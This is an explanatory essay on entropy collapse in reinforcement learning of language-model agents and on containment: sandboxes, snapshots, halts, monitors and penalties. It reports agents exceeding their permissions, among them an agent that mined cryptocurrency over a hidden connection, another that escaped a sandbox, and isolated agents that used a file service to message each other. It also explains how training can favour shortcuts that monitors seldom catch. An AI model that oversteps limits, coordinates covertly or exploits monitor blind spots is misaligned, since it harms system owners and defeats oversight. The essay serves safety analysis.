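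Policy entropy often drops quickly during training, which researchers call entropy collapse. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps, by which time it had stopped exploring. If every token were either certain or a 50/50 choice between two options, the share of 50/50 choices would have fallen from 27% to 10%. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports that entropy on the training questions is a good guide to entropy on unseen ones, so a collapse probably extends to unseen questions too.

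A short calculation explains the drop. If an update changes the logits by small amounts Δz, then at τ = 1 the entropy changes by approximately

ΔH = −Cov(log π, Δz)

where the covariance is over tokens drawn from the policy. Entropy therefore falls when an update raises tokens that were already likely. Suppose a model chooses the right token with probability 0.8 and a wrong one with probability 0.2, and the update raises each logit in proportion to its advantage, meaning how far its reward exceeds the average. The likely token gains, so entropy falls. If the right token were the one with probability 0.2, entropy would rise. A competent model is usually in the first situation, and each success leaves it fewer alternatives to try next time.

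*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies three influences on this process: the diversity of the training data, updates that reuse data from an older policy, and the clipping threshold. PPO and related algorithms use clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction per round of data. This makes good but unusual choices slow to become common. With a fraction of 20%, a token at 80% can rise to 96% in one round, while a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2% and needs about 22 rounds to reach 50%.

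The same paper traces the collapse mainly to tokens with a positive advantage, and adjusts how much those tokens count in the update. Other methods add an entropy bonus, like the one that keeps σ from collapsing in control tasks. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) orders the training questions from low to high entropy and penalises changes to low-entropy tokens, most strongly where the covariance is high. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) reviews a study in which updating only the high-entropy tokens, where the model has a real choice, improved performance more efficiently, especially in larger models.

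The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a more radical approach. It treats a mathematical problem as a tree of steps with a reward of 0 or 1 at the end, and derives the best policy from the values of a fixed random policy, so there is no gradual optimisation in which entropy could collapse. Random steps in a proof do no damage, but someone would have to make random commands harmless before using this approach on a live computer.

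These remedies are all meant to improve learning. Like SAC's entropy target, they don't limit the consequences of actions, so an agent can have a healthy entropy while it experiments with dangerous commands. Too much entropy is also a problem, since *What Broke & Why* describes high-entropy output as incoherent. Entropy collapse is indirectly relevant to safety, because *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* reports that more severe collapse goes with worse calibration, meaning that the model's confidence is a poorer guide to whether it is right. An agent that asks for help only when its confidence is low would then ask at the wrong times.

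### Slips and plans

Lowering the temperature protects well against slips. If a wrong token has a 1% chance at τ = 1 and the right one has 99%, lowering τ to 0.5 reduces the wrong token's chance to about 1 in 10,000.

A language model makes each token fit the ones before it, though, so a harmful series of commands is rarely a string of independent accidents. Suppose a plan needs 50 particular tokens. If each had an independent 1% chance, the plan would have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But once the agent has written the first words, each further token might have a 98% chance, and the agent would then complete the plan word for word 36% of the time. The important random choice comes at the start and the rest follows from it, much as noise drawn once per episode pushed the robot steadily towards the ledge.

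Lowering the temperature at that first choice can make a harmful plan less likely or more likely. If there is one alternative and the harmful plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance at τ = 1, lowering the temperature to τ = 0.5 cuts that chance to about 1 in a million. If the harmful plan instead starts with a 60% chance, because it looks like the best way to finish the task, its chance rises to 69% at τ = 0.5 and 98% at τ = 0.1. Training can move a plan from the first case to the second, because an unauthorised shortcut that earns more reward becomes more likely with every update, and lowering the temperature does not prevent this.

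*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. This suggests that useful and dangerous tendencies can be closely related. Persistence doesn't come from random sampling, so an agent that kept trying would still do so at a temperature of zero.

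Risk accumulates over many episodes as it does over a robot's noisy actions, but the simple formula for the total risk assumes that the episodes are independent. Language-model agents can break this assumption by sharing discoveries, as some did during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), agents that were supposed to be isolated used an internal file service as a message board.

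### No distance to the edge

The upper bound on σ was proportional to the margin between the mean action and the danger, but commands have no such margin. A command that deletes temporary files may differ by a single token from one that deletes a customer database, and two commands with no tokens in common may do the same thing. Without a useful measure of distance between commands, an agent has no constant L with which to infer the safety of an untried command from its neighbours, and a safety layer can't compute the smallest correction.

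Danger also depends on what the agent is allowed to do. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that found freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Posting it went beyond their instructions, and no measure computed from the text alone would reveal that.

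Shields carry over better because they need only a rule about which actions to allow. The agent framework in *Let It Flow* (2025), Alibaba's report on its ROME model, runs checks before and after each tool call and can intercept destructive commands. Such a check works when the command's form shows that it is destructive. It is much less useful for a network connection that would be legitimate in one task and harmful in another, or for a script whose effect is unknown until it runs.

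### Sandboxes

Developers therefore try to limit what any command can affect. A sandbox is a restricted computing environment that gives the agent its own files and only the network access it is supposed to have. If the sandbox works as intended, the agent can damage only the sandbox, whatever temperature it samples at.

Even that damage can be reversible. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes the sandboxes in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trains and evaluates its models. The system can save a snapshot of a sandbox's disk and later restore it as a new sandbox, which can bring back deleted files. The snapshot covers only the disk, so restoring it can't undo a message the agent has already sent. DSec also needs access controls, because some agents have compromised their tasks or disrupted the environments they ran in.

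A simulated robot's actions can't affect anything outside the simulator. A language-model agent's sandbox, however, is a real computer, usually connected to others, so a flaw in its isolation exposes outside systems to the agent's exploration.

A documented case occurred during the training of ROME, a language-model agent. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the servers training the model. The team first suspected a configuration error or an intruder. But the violations recurred across several runs, and when the engineers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records, they found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The agent had probed the internal network, opened a hidden connection to an outside machine and used the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. It had not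 been prompted to do any of this, and its tasks didn't require it.

The matching logs are good evidence that the agent took these actions, but weaker evidence of why. *Let It Flow* calls the behaviour an instrumental side effect of tool use under reinforcement learning. However, it doesn't show that mining or hidden connections earned the agent more reward, and it doesn't compare temperatures or entropy levels. The first warning came from the firewall rather than the training curves, which shows the limits of monitoring the learning process.

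The team responded mostly by changing the policy. They built tasks with hidden security traps, such as a code edit that could lead the agent to alter protected system files, and paired them with example solutions that avoid the traps, for later training. These examples resemble the demonstrations that robotics researchers use to start an agent from safe behaviour. Training on them may make bad plans rarer, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid traps the designers didn't think of.

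### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI had already strengthened its containment when a smaller escape occurred on 20 September 2026. An agent practising a search task in a sandbox sent questions to an outside chatbot through a flaw in the network settings. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, adds that the agent had earlier used its built-in search tool and tried unsuccessfully to reach a search engine directly. If so, contacting the chatbot looks like another attempt at the task, which is consistent with a coherent plan.

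OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published that November, describes its current approach, which puts containment first during research. As 日本時事新聞 explains, OpenAI doesn't think it can yet rely on alignment alone, meaning training a model to behave as intended, to prevent harm. Frontier training now runs without internet access. Restricted sandboxes sit inside virtual machines, and a further boundary cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models look for ways out.

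If an agent that will search the live web were trained offline, it would have to practise on stored or simulated pages, which would bring back the sim-to-real gap.

The September incident also showed how long human intervention can take. The monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it 3 minutes later, but the job wasn't stopped for 2.5 hours. Under OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from the month before, staff were expected to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false.

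A central system can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's program has no stop function. An agent that runs a command every ten seconds would run 900 commands in 2.5 hours, but only three or four in 35 seconds. 日本時事新聞 mentions a research job with 10,000 agents working on a mathematical problem. At the same pace, they would run 35,000 commands before the halt took effect. A fast halt limits a disaster that unfolds over hours, but does little about one that a single command can cause.

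### Learned checks and penalties

OpenAI's monitoring is the nearest counterpart to a safety critic for language-model agents. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it samples and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which are slower and use more computing. The investigators examine the agent's actions and its written reasoning. This extra computing is hard to avoid. If one tool call in a million is harmful and a classifier raises a false alarm on one in a thousand, it produces about a thousand false alarms for every harmful call, and something has to sort through them. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the model output it covers.

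Recovery RL replaced a dangerous action before the robot took it. OpenAI's August system instead raises an alert, so it reduces harm but may not prevent the first harmful act. It may also miss some harmful acts. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes research, some of it by Anthropic, in which a model's written reasoning did not always reflect its real motives.

Developers can also use what they detect to improve training. OpenAI says it is improving its reward models, the networks that score behaviour, to better detect and discourage unsafe acts. According to 北京商报, the reward in the September run already penalised escapes of this kind, but the agent escaped anyway. We can't tell from one incident how many others the penalty prevented. OpenAI reportedly chose to begin a new run with more alignment measures rather than restart that one.

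A penalty, whether fixed or learned by a Lagrangian method, acts only on detected harm. Suppose an unauthorised shortcut earns 1 extra point, the monitor catches it 90% of the time, and the penalty is 10 points. The shortcut loses 8 points on average, so training discourages it. A variant that the monitor catches only 5% of the time gains half a point on average, so training encourages it. Raising the penalty to 100 points discourages that variant, but training still encourages one that the monitor catches only 0.5% of the time. The Atari agent similarly found a blind spot in its Blocker, and a language model has far more ways to vary a plan. For the same reason, OpenAI has tried to design its training so that models don't learn to hide their intentions in their written reasoning.

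OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The eventual aim is a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI acknowledges that equal rigour is difficult because new abilities appear at each level of capability. Condon reports that OpenAI said it expected to have to pause again when it announced the September pause.
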